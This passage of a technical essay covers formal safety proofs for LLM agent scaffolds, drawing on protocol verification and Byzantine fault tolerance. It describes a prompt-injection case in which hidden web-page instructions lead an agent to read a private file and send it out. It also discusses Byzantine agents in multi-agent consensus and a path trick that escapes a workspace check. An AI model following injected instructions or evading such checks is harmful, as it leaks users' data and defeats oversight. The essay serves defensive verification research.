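Ivan cannot decrypt Bob's reply, so he gets Alice to do it. She expects a message of this form from Ivan and cannot tell that Bob wrote it. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to message 2, which becomes $\{N_a, N_b, B\}_A$. Alice then finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and stops. Ivan cannot change the name because he cannot decrypt the message.

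FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one.

Every message in the attack looks normal to the honest user who receives it, and only the sequence is harmful. People had overlooked the sequence for 17 years, and Lowe mentions a mistaken published proof that the protocol was correct. An analysis that assumes an arbitrary adversary covers every sequence the adversary's powers allow, so nobody has to think of the harmful one in advance.

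The analyst still has to choose the attacker's powers. Needham and Schroeder had in mind users who want to communicate securely, and Cortier and Kremer concede that it is debatable whether Lowe's discovery counts as an attack on the protocol as intended. The attack would not exist if Ivan were an outsider with whom Alice never starts a conversation. Similarly, a budget proof that leaves out the model provider's browser can miss attacks that use it.

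### What can be decided automatically

Dolev and Yao gave fast algorithms for some very simple protocols. For protocols in general, with no limit on the number of sessions (runs of the protocol), no algorithm can decide whether a secret stays secret. Cortier and Kremer prove this using the Post correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, produces the same string when the left-hand words are joined as when the right-hand words are joined.

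One participant in the protocol accepts an encrypted pair of strings and returns, for each pair on the list, an encrypted copy extended by that pair. The attacker can send any result back to be extended again. Each result comes with the secret, encrypted so that the attacker can read it only after obtaining an encrypted pair of two equal strings. The attacker can therefore learn the secret exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

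With a fixed number of sessions, deciding whether an attack exists is possible even though the attacker still has infinitely many messages to choose from. The procedure leaves the unknown parts of a message as variables and fills them in only as far as the recipient's checks require. Michaël Rusinowitch and Mathieu Turuani proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-complete under this restriction. According to Cortier and Kremer, tools of this kind handle two or three sessions in reasonable time, and finding no attack doesn't rule out one that needs more sessions.

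ProVerif and Tamarin can analyze protocols with an unlimited number of sessions, but they may never finish. ProVerif simplifies the protocol in a way that gives the attacker extra powers, so it sometimes reports false attacks, like the spurious counterexamples that havoc produces. Tamarin searches backwards from a violation, and a user can help it by supplying intermediate lemmas, much as a developer supplies an invariant for a scaffold.

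### When the symbolic attacker covers a real one

Real attackers work with strings of bits and can do arithmetic on them, which the deduction rules don't allow. Prost (2023), in *Introduction à la sécurité informatique*, gives the example of a cipher that adds the key to the message. If someone uses the same key twice, subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels it:

$$(M_1 + K) - (M_2 + K) = M_1 - M_2.$$

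The attacker learns how the messages differ without having the key. Lowe similarly warns that his proof doesn't apply to cipher block chaining, a common encryption mode, when the mode lets an intruder cut an encrypted message into smaller encrypted messages.

A *computational soundness* theorem gives conditions under which a symbolic proof also covers attackers who compute on bits. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved the first one in 2000, for an attacker who only listens. Take a symbolic message and replace every encrypted part that the listener cannot open with a blank box. Two messages are equivalent, written $M_1 \equiv M_2$, if they then look the same apart from the names of keys. Abadi and Rogaway proved that

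$$M_1 \equiv M_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad [\![M_1]\!] \approx [\![M_2]\!],$$

where $[\![M]\!]$ is the distribution of actual bit strings for $M$, and $\approx$ means that no efficient algorithm can tell two distributions apart with more than a negligible advantage. The encryption has to hide even the length of a message and whether two messages use the same key, and no key may encrypt itself, directly or through a cycle of other keys.

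Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) dealt with attackers who also send messages. They built an idealised library of cryptographic operations that supports symbolic proofs and has an implementation they proved secure under active attack. Using the library, they showed that Lowe's repaired protocol resists arbitrary active attacks if its implementation uses standard, provably secure cryptography.

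The counterpart for a model call is the earlier soundness condition, $\mathrm{Real}(s) \subseteq \mathrm{Abs}(s)$. For havoc on raw text, the part of this condition about the answer needs no probability or computational hardness assumptions, because every answer is a string and havoc allows any string. It is harder to show that the call has no other effects.

This changes if a designer restricts the model to texts it could have built from its inputs. A real model might produce some other text by luck, so the strict inclusion is false. The theorem would instead have to bound the probability of leaving the restricted set:

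$$\text{for every } \sigma:\quad \Pr\big[\text{the run of } S \text{ with } \sigma \text{ is outside } \mathrm{Runs}(S,\text{restricted})\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The earlier bound of $n/2^{128}$ on guessing a random key is a small theorem of this type.

### Limiting a model to what it has seen

The Dolev-Yao attacker can send any message $m$ that it can derive from its knowledge $K$ (written $K \vdash m$), while a havocked model can return any value of its output type, including a secret it has never received.

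Suppose no outgoing email may contain a random access key that the scaffold never shows the model. Plain havoc makes the adversary too strong for the designer to prove this, as it did for the code that lifts the spending limit. If $K$ contains only what the scaffold has sent to the model, the designer can prove the invariant that the key is not derivable from $K$. This proof is about single runs, so it doesn't need the two copies of the scaffold that the general secrecy check uses. The same restriction could limit payees. If the scaffold gives each payee a long random reference, a restricted model can name only payees whose references it has received.

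The budget proof gains nothing from this, since any attacker can write the number 500.

The deduction rules would also have to be much broader than those for encryption. A model that has seen a password can write it in another alphabet, spell it backwards or spread it over three emails. To be safe, the rules must let the model compute anything from its inputs. They would then exclude only values that are independent of those inputs and practically impossible to guess.

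Guessing is the main risk. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) notes that guessing a key is impossible in the Dolev-Yao model. That is a reasonable idealisation for a random 128-bit key but not for a four-digit code, which an attacker with five different guesses would find with probability 1 in 2,000, or about 500 times in a million runs.

A model's training also gives it knowledge that is not in $K$. It may know a charity's account number or a password from an old leak, and it can work out an employee's email address from the company's usual pattern. Nobody can list everything a model learned in training, so a proof that treats "not in this conversation" as "unknown to the model" may be wrong. Partial clues to a secret are also a problem. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (2026) relaxes the rule that an attacker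 either knows a secret or doesn't, and lets evidence about the secret accumulate gradually.

The restriction therefore seems safe only for long random values that the scaffold generates and keeps from the model. Cryptographic signatures can play a similar role. Zheng and Yang assume that the attacker can make the model request any operation, with any arguments and destination, but cannot forge a signature. The scaffold then acts only on evidence that the model cannot fabricate.

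### Formal analyses of agent protocols

Model calls usually cross a network, so a Dolev-Yao attacker may sit between the scaffold and the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) uses ProVerif to check a design that protects this path from the machine relaying the messages, although the check doesn't cover message length or timing. Keeping the model's inputs secret requires this protection, but enforcing the payment agent's budget doesn't, because the verification already allows for any answer from the model, including a forged one.

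*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the payment agent. It models four protocols through which agents buy goods and services: x402, MPP, ACP and AP2. A Dolev-Yao attacker controls the untrusted channels, and the agent may choose the wrong service, alter the terms or repeat requests, for any reason. Of the 86 cases in Tamarin, 46 reproduced known problems or served as calibration, and 40 were new findings.

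The x402 specification lets a server deliver an order while the payment is still waiting to enter the Cardano blockchain. It recommends waiting for confirmation but doesn't require it. Tamarin found a run in which the server delivers and the payment is then rolled back. Jiang and colleagues changed the model so that only a confirmed payment triggers delivery, and Tamarin proved that confirmation always comes first. It also proved that delivery is still possible, since a protocol that never delivers would meet the requirement too. The proofs concern symbolic models of the specifications, and the researchers backed up ten representative findings with code tests, message format checks or executable traces.

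Other work covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents delegate tasks to each other. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) add three powers to the Dolev-Yao attacker: injecting instructions into tool outputs, exaggerating what a tool or agent is entitled to do, and passing on more authority than someone delegated. They chose the specification language TLA+ and its model checker over ProVerif and Tamarin because their requirements, such as user consent, go beyond cryptography, and because they could turn the model checker's counterexamples into tests of real software. The checker explores only systems of a fixed, small size, so finding no violations in them doesn't prove that larger systems meet the requirements.

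*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, applies this approach to MCP, A2A and three other protocols. It reports 35 weaknesses in the specifications, supported by 80 tests of implementations, and 30 further failures that appear only when protocols or servers work together. In its main example, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page and another to read local files. Instructions hidden in the page lead the agent to read a private file and send it out. As in Lowe's attack, each message is valid and the harm comes from the sequence. Some of the 35 weaknesses break no rule, because the specification only recommends the relevant safeguard or never mentions it.

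Under havoc, prompt injection doesn't need its own attacker action, but including one helps explain a failure because the trace then shows whether an attacker was needed.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, study an attacker who obeys the A2A specification completely, including its optional safeguards. They used a language model to help turn the specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks. They report 11 vulnerabilities. For example, the protocol doesn't tie a conversation to the client that started it, and a user's identity is lost when one agent delegates to another. Implementing the protocol correctly would not be enough to remove these weaknesses.

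Expert review confirmed 73.3% of the attacks that the method proposed. Because a language model did much of the extraction and analysis, the method can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) also defines a formal model of MCP, but its claim that a combined defence covers 91% of the threats it lists is theoretical.

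## The precedent of Byzantine faults in distributed systems

The Dolev-Yao attacker interferes with messages between honest parties. Research on distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, often assumes instead that messages arrive reliably but some of the participants are faulty. A participant, called a *process*, has a *Byzantine fault* if it may do anything at all, including sending conflicting messages to different peers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals plan an attack by messenger while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". Using havoc to represent a model's answers makes the same assumption about those answers.

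### Why three processes cannot cope with one liar

Suppose process R reads an invoice and sends the amount to processes A and B, which each keep a copy of the accounts. If A and B are both correct, they must record the same amount. If R is correct, every correct process must record the amount R sent. Because R might send them different amounts, A and B also send each other the amount they received. Recipients know who sent each message, but the messages are not signed.

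| Faulty process | R tells A | R tells B | A reports to B | B reports to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| R | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| A | 90 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

When B is faulty, A receives 60 from R and 90 from B, and has to record 60 because R is correct. When R is faulty, A receives the same values, so it records 60 again. B receives 90 from R and 60 from A whether R or A is faulty. R is correct when A is faulty, so B has to record 90 in both cases. Therefore, when R is faulty, A records 60 and B records 90, although neither A nor B is faulty.

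Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the faulty processor can keep its later messages consistent with its earlier ones. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the rigorous proof, which allows any number of rounds. According to Microsoft's page for the paper, people had generally assumed until then that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

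The general result is that $n$ processes can reach agreement despite $f$ Byzantine ones exactly when

$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

Fewer are not enough because $3f$ processes can form three groups of $f$ that act as R, A and B.

Four processes can tolerate one fault. R sends its amount to A, B and C, which forward what they received to each other. Each then takes the majority of its three reports, or a default value if no two match. If R is correct, at most one report is false, so the majority is right. If R is faulty, A, B and C are all correct and forward exactly what they received, so they have the same three reports and reach the same result. Tolerating $f$ faults takes $f+1$ rounds of messages.

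If R signs its amount, a faulty B can no longer claim that R sent 90. Pease and colleagues prove that signatures make agreement possible with any number of faulty processes, as long as messages arrive on time.

### Agreement without a clock

These protocols need a limit on delays so that a process can determine when to stop waiting for a message. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers systems without such a limit. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take any length of time, and processes may run at any speed, so no process can tell a crashed process from a slow one. The paper proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions if a single process may crash, even when no process sends false messages.

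In the proof, each process starts with 0 or 1, and the group must settle on one of the two. A state is *open* if both decisions are still possible. Some starting state must be open. If none were, we could start from a state that leads to 0 and change one process's input at a time until we reached a state that leads to 1, and at some point changing a single process's input would flip the decision. But if that process crashed before sending anything, the others would never learn its input, so they would have to decide the same way in both cases.

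The next step is to show that the group can stay in open states forever. Suppose that delivering a certain message to process $p$ always settled the decision. Then, for some other event, delivering the message before it would lead to 0 and delivering it afterwards would lead to 1. If that event happens at a different process, the order makes no difference, which is a contradiction. If it happens at $p$, suppose $p$ pauses. The others have to decide without it because it may have crashed. But $p$ can then resume and handle the two events in either order, and one of the orders contradicts the decision.

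So there is always a way to deliver the oldest waiting message and end in another open state. Repeating this gives a run in which every message arrives and no process crashes, but no process ever decides. The protocol fails because it has to allow for a crash that doesn't happen. Eventual delivery is a fairness assumption, and here it isn't strong enough to guarantee progress.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, recovered a guarantee of reaching a decision by assuming that delays are eventually bounded. In one version, a known limit $\Delta$ holds from some moment onwards, the *global stabilization time*, but the processes don't know when that is. The protocols reach a decision within a bounded time after it, so in practice the limit has to hold only long enough for them to decide. They need $2f+1$ processes to withstand $f$ crashes and,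 even with signed messages, $3f+1$ to withstand $f$ Byzantine faults.

The protocols never produce disagreement, even if delays stay unbounded forever. If two correct processes did disagree, they would do so at some definite moment, and delays could still become bounded afterwards. The protocol would then have failed in a run where delays eventually become bounded, which contradicts its proof.

### Assumptions for progress only

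A scaffold can follow the same rule by ensuring that its checks for preventing harm don't depend on assumptions about the model, the network or a clock. Suppose the payment agent sends 60, gets no reply from the bank for 30 seconds, treats the payment as failed and sends it again. If the bank was only slow, 120 leaves the account. The earlier shield for late confirmations avoids this by counting the 60 as spent, so a slow bank can delay the invoice but cannot cause the agent to exceed its budget.

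Dwork and colleagues' argument also applies to language models. If a scaffold without a call limit provably stays within budget with every model that *eventually* gives valid answers, then it stays within budget with every model. Any overspend would happen after finitely many answers, and a second model could give those same answers and only valid ones from then on. That second model would satisfy the assumption and still overspend, which contradicts the proof.

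A fairness assumption of this kind therefore neither harms nor helps a safety proof. An assumption with a deadline, such as "a valid answer comes within ten tries", is riskier. It excludes some finite runs, so a safety proof that relies on it may not hold for the real model.

### A scaffold has no correct majority

Byzantine protocols without signatures need more than two-thirds of the processes to be correct. A scaffold with one model has no correct majority to rely on, because its only participant is untrusted. Safety proofs for agent software do not need a correct majority, because the scaffold itself checks each action.

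A designer could add more models and let them vote. If the scaffold collects the votes itself, no model can send different votes to different peers, and $2f+1$ models are enough to outvote $f$ wrong ones. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes that all correct processors produce the same output from the same input. Two correct models may word a reply differently, so the scaffold has to compare parsed answers such as Pay(60).

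A value for $f$ is harder to justify. Designers often justify one by assuming that models fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells agent software, calculates that a vote among five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, reduces the error rate to 0.11%. The calculation assumes that calls with different random seeds produce independent errors, though the paper also considers correlated errors. If all five agents always failed together, the error rate would still be 5%. An attacker who finds a text that misleads one copy of a model can show it to the other copies too.

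Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested independence directly. They registered their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the main data, then ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the remaining 6,000.

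| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, out of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Other model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Other model, other vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

With two instances of one model, at least one failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those (90%). If failures had been independent, the share would have been about 24%.

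Changing the model reduced the overlap significantly, but changing the vendor as well had no reliable further effect. The drop to 73.6% for a different model from the same vendor is partly misleading, because the smaller model failed far more often and so had more failures that the other model didn't share. The odds ratio avoids this problem by dividing the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It equals 1 if failures are independent. The odds ratios for the same vendor and a different vendor did not differ significantly, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that changing the vendor would help.

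In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second's. That can't be the whole explanation, because failures also overlapped strongly in smaller secondary experiments where the agents never saw each other's work. Another likely cause is that some missions are hard for every model. Overlapping failures weaken a voting scheme whatever their cause. However, the study used small models and counted failures without checking whether the agents gave the *same* wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, a vote can at least reveal the disagreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

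Programs written by models show a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pairs of programs written in different languages for the same task. In most pairs at least one program never failed, but in 81 of the 146 pairs where a correlation could be calculated, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that programs from the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and that stronger models have more distinctive failures.

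Voting can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. For the payment agent, a vote might make the right amount more likely, but the budget proof does not depend on it.

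### Letting the models run the protocol

In the designs above, the scaffold counts the votes. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), the models had to reach agreement themselves. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sent all the others a proposed number with a justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or without a result after 50 rounds. Consensus counted as valid if all the honest agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers.

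With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. It was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs per setting. Valid consensus became rarer, mostly because runs timed out. The agents seldom settled on a wrong number, so the Byzantine agents mostly harmed liveness. The stopping rule contributes to the timeouts. With four Byzantine agents in a group of twelve, a two-thirds majority is eight votes, which equals the number of honest agents, so a single hesitant honest agent can keep the run going.

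The experiment tested two small models from one family against one attack strategy, so its percentages are weak evidence about stronger models. The task is trivial for ordinary code. Every agent receives the same list of proposals, so without Byzantine agents a program that always picks the lowest number reaches valid consensus in one round. The Byzantine agents in this experiment had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't make agents following this rule disagree, though they could get them to adopt a Byzantine agent's number. This suggests that the models should supply the proposals and the scaffold should run the protocol.

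*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this with a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent answers a question, sends its answer to its neighbours in the network, and has its own model score the answers it receives. The agent discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. $F$ is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the design allows for. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on each sender's self-reported confidence, which a Byzantine agent can set to the maximum.

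The network must also have enough connections that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside that group. Discarding $F$ answers then cannot cut the network into isolated parts.

The researchers tested seven agents. Four used a strong model, two used a weak one, and one was an adversary. They set $F$ to 3 and tried three network layouts. The table gives the accuracy of the honest agents' majority answer.

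| Questions | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 38 to 49% | 78 to 79% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 16.7 to 26.7% | 76.7 to 83.3% |

On the mathematics problems, the strong agents were right 77 to 81% of the time before they exchanged answers. The method kept the adversary and the weak agents from lowering the strong agents' accuracy, but didn't make the group more accurate than a strong agent alone.

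Lee and colleagues also prove that a reliable agent keeps only answers that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. A language model assigns the scores, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. If the scoring model tends to make the same mistake as the sender, it may give a wrong answer full marks. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) combines the scores of several evaluators so that a minority cannot distort the result much, but this requires an honest majority of evaluators.

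## Machine-checked safety proofs of agent frameworks

Informal arguments about scaffolds deserve the same suspicion that Lamport and colleagues had of informal arguments about faulty processes, especially when there are too many cases for a person to keep track of. In a machine-checked proof, a program checks every step. Moon and Varshney produced such a proof for PocketFlow, a 100-line framework for building agents. Their Dafny code declares the language model as a method without a body:

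```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
    returns (action: Action)
```

The `extern` marker declares an external method. `c` holds fixed settings, such as the list of permitted tools, and `v` holds the framework's current state. Because the method has no postcondition, the call can return any value of type `Action`.

### Matching the framework to a specification

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a *labelled transition system*. In state $s$, the model supplies an action $a$. The system then emits a *boundary event* $e$, such as reading a file, and moves to state $s'$. If it rejects the action, the event is one that has no effect. A *boundary policy* $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ is a condition that every step must meet. For the payment agent, the policy could be

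$$e = \mathrm{Paid}(x)\ \Rightarrow\ x \ge 0 \ \wedge\ sent + x \le 100,$$

where $sent$ is the total before the step.

The proof uses two transition systems. The abstract system $M$ is a short specification of permitted behaviour, and the concrete system $I$ describes what the framework does. For the payment agent, $M$ could track only `sent`. If the action is a payment within the budget, $M$ may pay or do nothing. On any other action, it does nothing. $I$ has the agent's own variables `spent`, `calls` and `done`.

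A relation $\mathcal{R}$ pairs abstract states with concrete ones, and a relation $\mathcal{Q}$ does the same for events. In the example, two states are related if `sent` equals `spent`, and two events are related if they are the same. The framework refines the specification if three conditions hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{R1:}\quad & \text{the starting states satisfy } (s_M^0, s_I^0)\in\mathcal{R}.\\
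\text{R2:}\quad & \text{if } (s_M,s_I)\in\mathcal{R} \text{ and } s_I \xrightarrow{\,a/e_I\,} s_I', \text{ then some step } s_M \xrightarrow{\,a/e_M\,} s_M'\\
& \text{has } (s_M',s_I')\in\mathcal{R} \text{ and } (e_M,e_I)\in\mathcal{Q}.\\
\text{R3:}\quad & \text{whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract one meets its policy } \Pi_M,\\
& \text{the concrete one meets its policy } \Pi_I.
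\end{aligned}
$$

The proof depends mostly on R2. Suppose the payment agent has stopped and ignores a further Pay(10). $M$ can match this by doing nothing, which is why the specification has to permit inaction. If the agent had no budget check, it would execute Pay(500), no step of $M$ would match, and the proof would fail.

Moon and Varshney's main result, Theorem 3.2, also assumes that $M$ meets its own policy $\Pi_M$ at every step, for every sequence of actions. It concludes that $I$ meets $\Pi_I$ at every step, whatever model supplies the actions. The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary run of $I$, with $M$ given the same actions. By R1, the two systems start in related states. If their states are related after $i$ steps, R2 gives a matching step of $M$ that leaves them related again, so the whole run has an abstract counterpart. Because $M$ meets $\Pi_M$ on every action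 sequence, R3 implies that $I$ meets $\Pi_I$ throughout the run.

A direct proof with an invariant, like the earlier budget proof, would also establish $\Pi_I$. A separate specification has the advantage of being shorter to review than the framework. People still have to review $\Pi_I$, because if it were always true, R3 would hold automatically and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Moon and Varshney therefore count $\Pi_I$ among the things a user has to trust.

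### The PocketFlow proof

A PocketFlow agent is a graph of nodes. Each node performs one piece of work and produces an action, and the framework follows the edge whose label matches that action. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy, described earlier, allows file reads only inside the workspace folder, allows tool calls only from an approved list, and limits the number of steps. Dafny also proves that the recorded history contains no violation of these rules.

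The theorem expresses the file rule as a test that the path starts with the workspace's path. This test is too weak if it compares plain text. With the workspace `/work`, the path `/work/../secrets` passes, but `..` means the parent folder, so the operating system opens `/secrets`. Something has to resolve such paths before the test. The proof would be valid even without that step, just as the proof about `spent` was valid when negative amounts made `spent` the wrong thing to measure.

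Dafny compiles the verified code to Python, and a small piece of connecting code supplies the model's actions. The theorem is about the transition system, so users have to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler. Moon and Varshney also tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves theorems about agents' memory in the proof assistant Lean, similarly states that checking the proof doesn't establish that the formal model matches a deployed scaffold.

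### Letting a language model write the specification

Writing two transition systems, two policies and the relations between them takes a lot of expert work. Moon and Varshney automated this work with a seven-phase PocketFlow pipeline in which Claude models write the Dafny files.

A model that can see the framework's code might write a specification that merely describes the code, which would then pass however unsafe it was. To prevent this, the pipeline has an *information barrier*. The step that writes the safety policy receives the interface and a template of properties, but not the implementation. Later steps see the implementation but cannot weaken the policy. Moon and Varshney express the barrier as

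$$\mathrm{MI}(P; I \mid R, \theta) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is the implementation, $R$ is the interface and template, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The equation means that, given $R$ and $\theta$, the policy $P$ carries no further information about the implementation. This is true by construction, but it would still be true if the model had memorised PocketFlow's public source code during training, because that knowledge would be part of $\theta$.

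Each specification must then pass three gates before the final verification:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline reduces the invariant to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and verification must again fail.

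Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions, each with and without the barrier. Every path through the two graphs passed all the gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56% more tokens than runs with it, because the model also read the whole repository.

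For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. The specifications written without it contained a few traces of the implementation but did not merely describe it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the barrier prevents the failure it was designed to prevent.

### A true statement about an empty list

For the document agent, the template didn't fit. This agent's most sensitive action is to add a document to a list called `docs_read`, which it may do only if the document is in `allowed_docs`. The template had neither field. It had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, with the rule

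$$\text{for every } j \text{ with } 0 \le j < |\texttt{tool\_calls}|:\quad \texttt{tool\_calls}[j] \in \texttt{allowed\_tools}.$$

With the barrier, the model used `tool_calls` in place of `docs_read`, so Dafny proved the intended rule under the wrong names. Without the barrier, the model had the information to distinguish the two fields, and it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The list stayed empty, so the rule held whatever documents the agent read.

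This specification passed all three gates because they never test whether each safety rule applies to anything. The deliberate mutations damage the invariant and the refinement proof, which were not vacuous. In one of the four runs, the pipeline therefore reported an agent as verified even though its main privilege was unregulated. Placing `assert false` in the code would not have revealed the problem either, because the assumptions were consistent.

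Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that each rule's list is non-empty in some reachable state. That check would catch this case, but it would miss a specification that records only some of an agent's sensitive actions.

### How much the theorem covers

In the abstract on the ICML website, Moon and Varshney write that the framework must enforce the policy "for every possible AI output". The full paper has the more accurate wording, "every typed action value". A parser converts the output into that value, and the proof does not verify the parser. If the parser misreads the text and produces the wrong action, the policy still holds, because the proof covers every action. But the proof does not cover a parser that has side effects or passes on something that isn't an `Action`.

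The tool rule only checks whether a called tool is on the approved list. If the list includes a general shell tool, the proof guarantees almost nothing of value, and if it includes a payment tool, the rule doesn't limit the amount paid. The method could express a budget, but the PocketFlow policy doesn't include one. Moon and Varshney also haven't yet tried the method on frameworks with dozens of action types, such as LangChain.

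They describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which appeared earlier in 2026, claims the first formalisation of information-flow defences for general agent programs. Both claims could be true, since one concerns the actions a framework permits and the other the data that may influence them. Priority depends on whether a programming language for agents counts as a framework, but this doesn't affect the strength of either guarantee.

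### Checking agent skills in three layers

Metere verifies *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as network access. Static analysis estimates every effect the scripts could have and compares the result with the declaration. A dispatcher refuses any request from the model for an undeclared capability. A bounded search looks for a sequence of requests that changes the outside world without a matching approval in the audit log.

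The dispatcher's guarantee holds for every request in a session of any length, but it covers only the capability. If a skill declares that it makes payments, the dispatcher allows both Pay(60) and Pay(500). The search covers sequences of calls only up to a fixed length. Metere's figure of about $2.1 \times 10^8$ sequences is for 10 capabilities and 8 calls, but the worked example has 3 capabilities and 100 calls, which gives $4^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ sequences. Metere reports that Z3, an automated solver, ruled out a violation within seconds. The published code contains no solver and enumerates sequences one by one, so it could not complete that search.

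The published static analysis also falls short of Metere's soundness theorem, which assumes that the analyser never misses an effect. The code searches scripts for text patterns. It cautiously treats constructs such as `eval` as capable of anything, but nobody has proved that the patterns catch every other indirect way to cause an effect.

The theorem that combines the layers has a mistake. Its conclusion is that every capability in a session's record is declared, but Metere's definition of the record includes requests that the dispatcher refused. An arbitrary model can request an undeclared capability at any time, and that capability will appear in the record even though the dispatcher refuses the request. Counting only executed calls would fix this.

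Metere sketches proofs of the theorems but does not machine-check them. The evidence for the implementation is 53 unit tests and a demonstration skill, all from the framework's developer, who is also the paper's only author. This is weak support for the claim that the method "categorically eliminates" several classes of attack. Errors would also be serious, because the framework stops asking a person to approve irreversible actions once a skill has passed.

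### A verified core that runs with the agent

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language whose enforcement core is written in Lean. Python code sends each proposed tool call to the compiled Lean program, which checks it and counts it against a quota before the tool runs. Many of the theorems are therefore about the functions that the deployed system runs. Users must still trust the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, Lean's compiler, and the declarations of what each tool does.

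One theorem proves that, for any sequence of calls the agent might propose, every call the core admits has permission from both the user and the application, and no permission is used beyond its quota. A failed call still counts against the quota, much as the payment agent's shield counts an unconfirmed payment as spent. The quotas limit the number of actions, not amounts, so a policy could permit one payment of up to 100 or five payments of up to 20, but not a total of 100 divided however the agent likes.

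The paper is mainly about what happens when someone changes a policy. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete B once and its second lets it delete A once, so it can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can't then delete B. The wider policy blocks a legitimate workflow and also lets the agent delete A twice.

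To certify that a policy change breaks nothing, Lean checks a relation between the old and new quota counters. Every call that succeeds under the old policy must also succeed under the new one and leave the counters related. Shivakumar and colleagues use this to show that everything previously permitted is still permitted. The argument is of the same kind as R1 and R2 but runs in the opposite direction, since Moon and Varshney match each step of the framework to a permitted one to show that nothing forbidden can happen.

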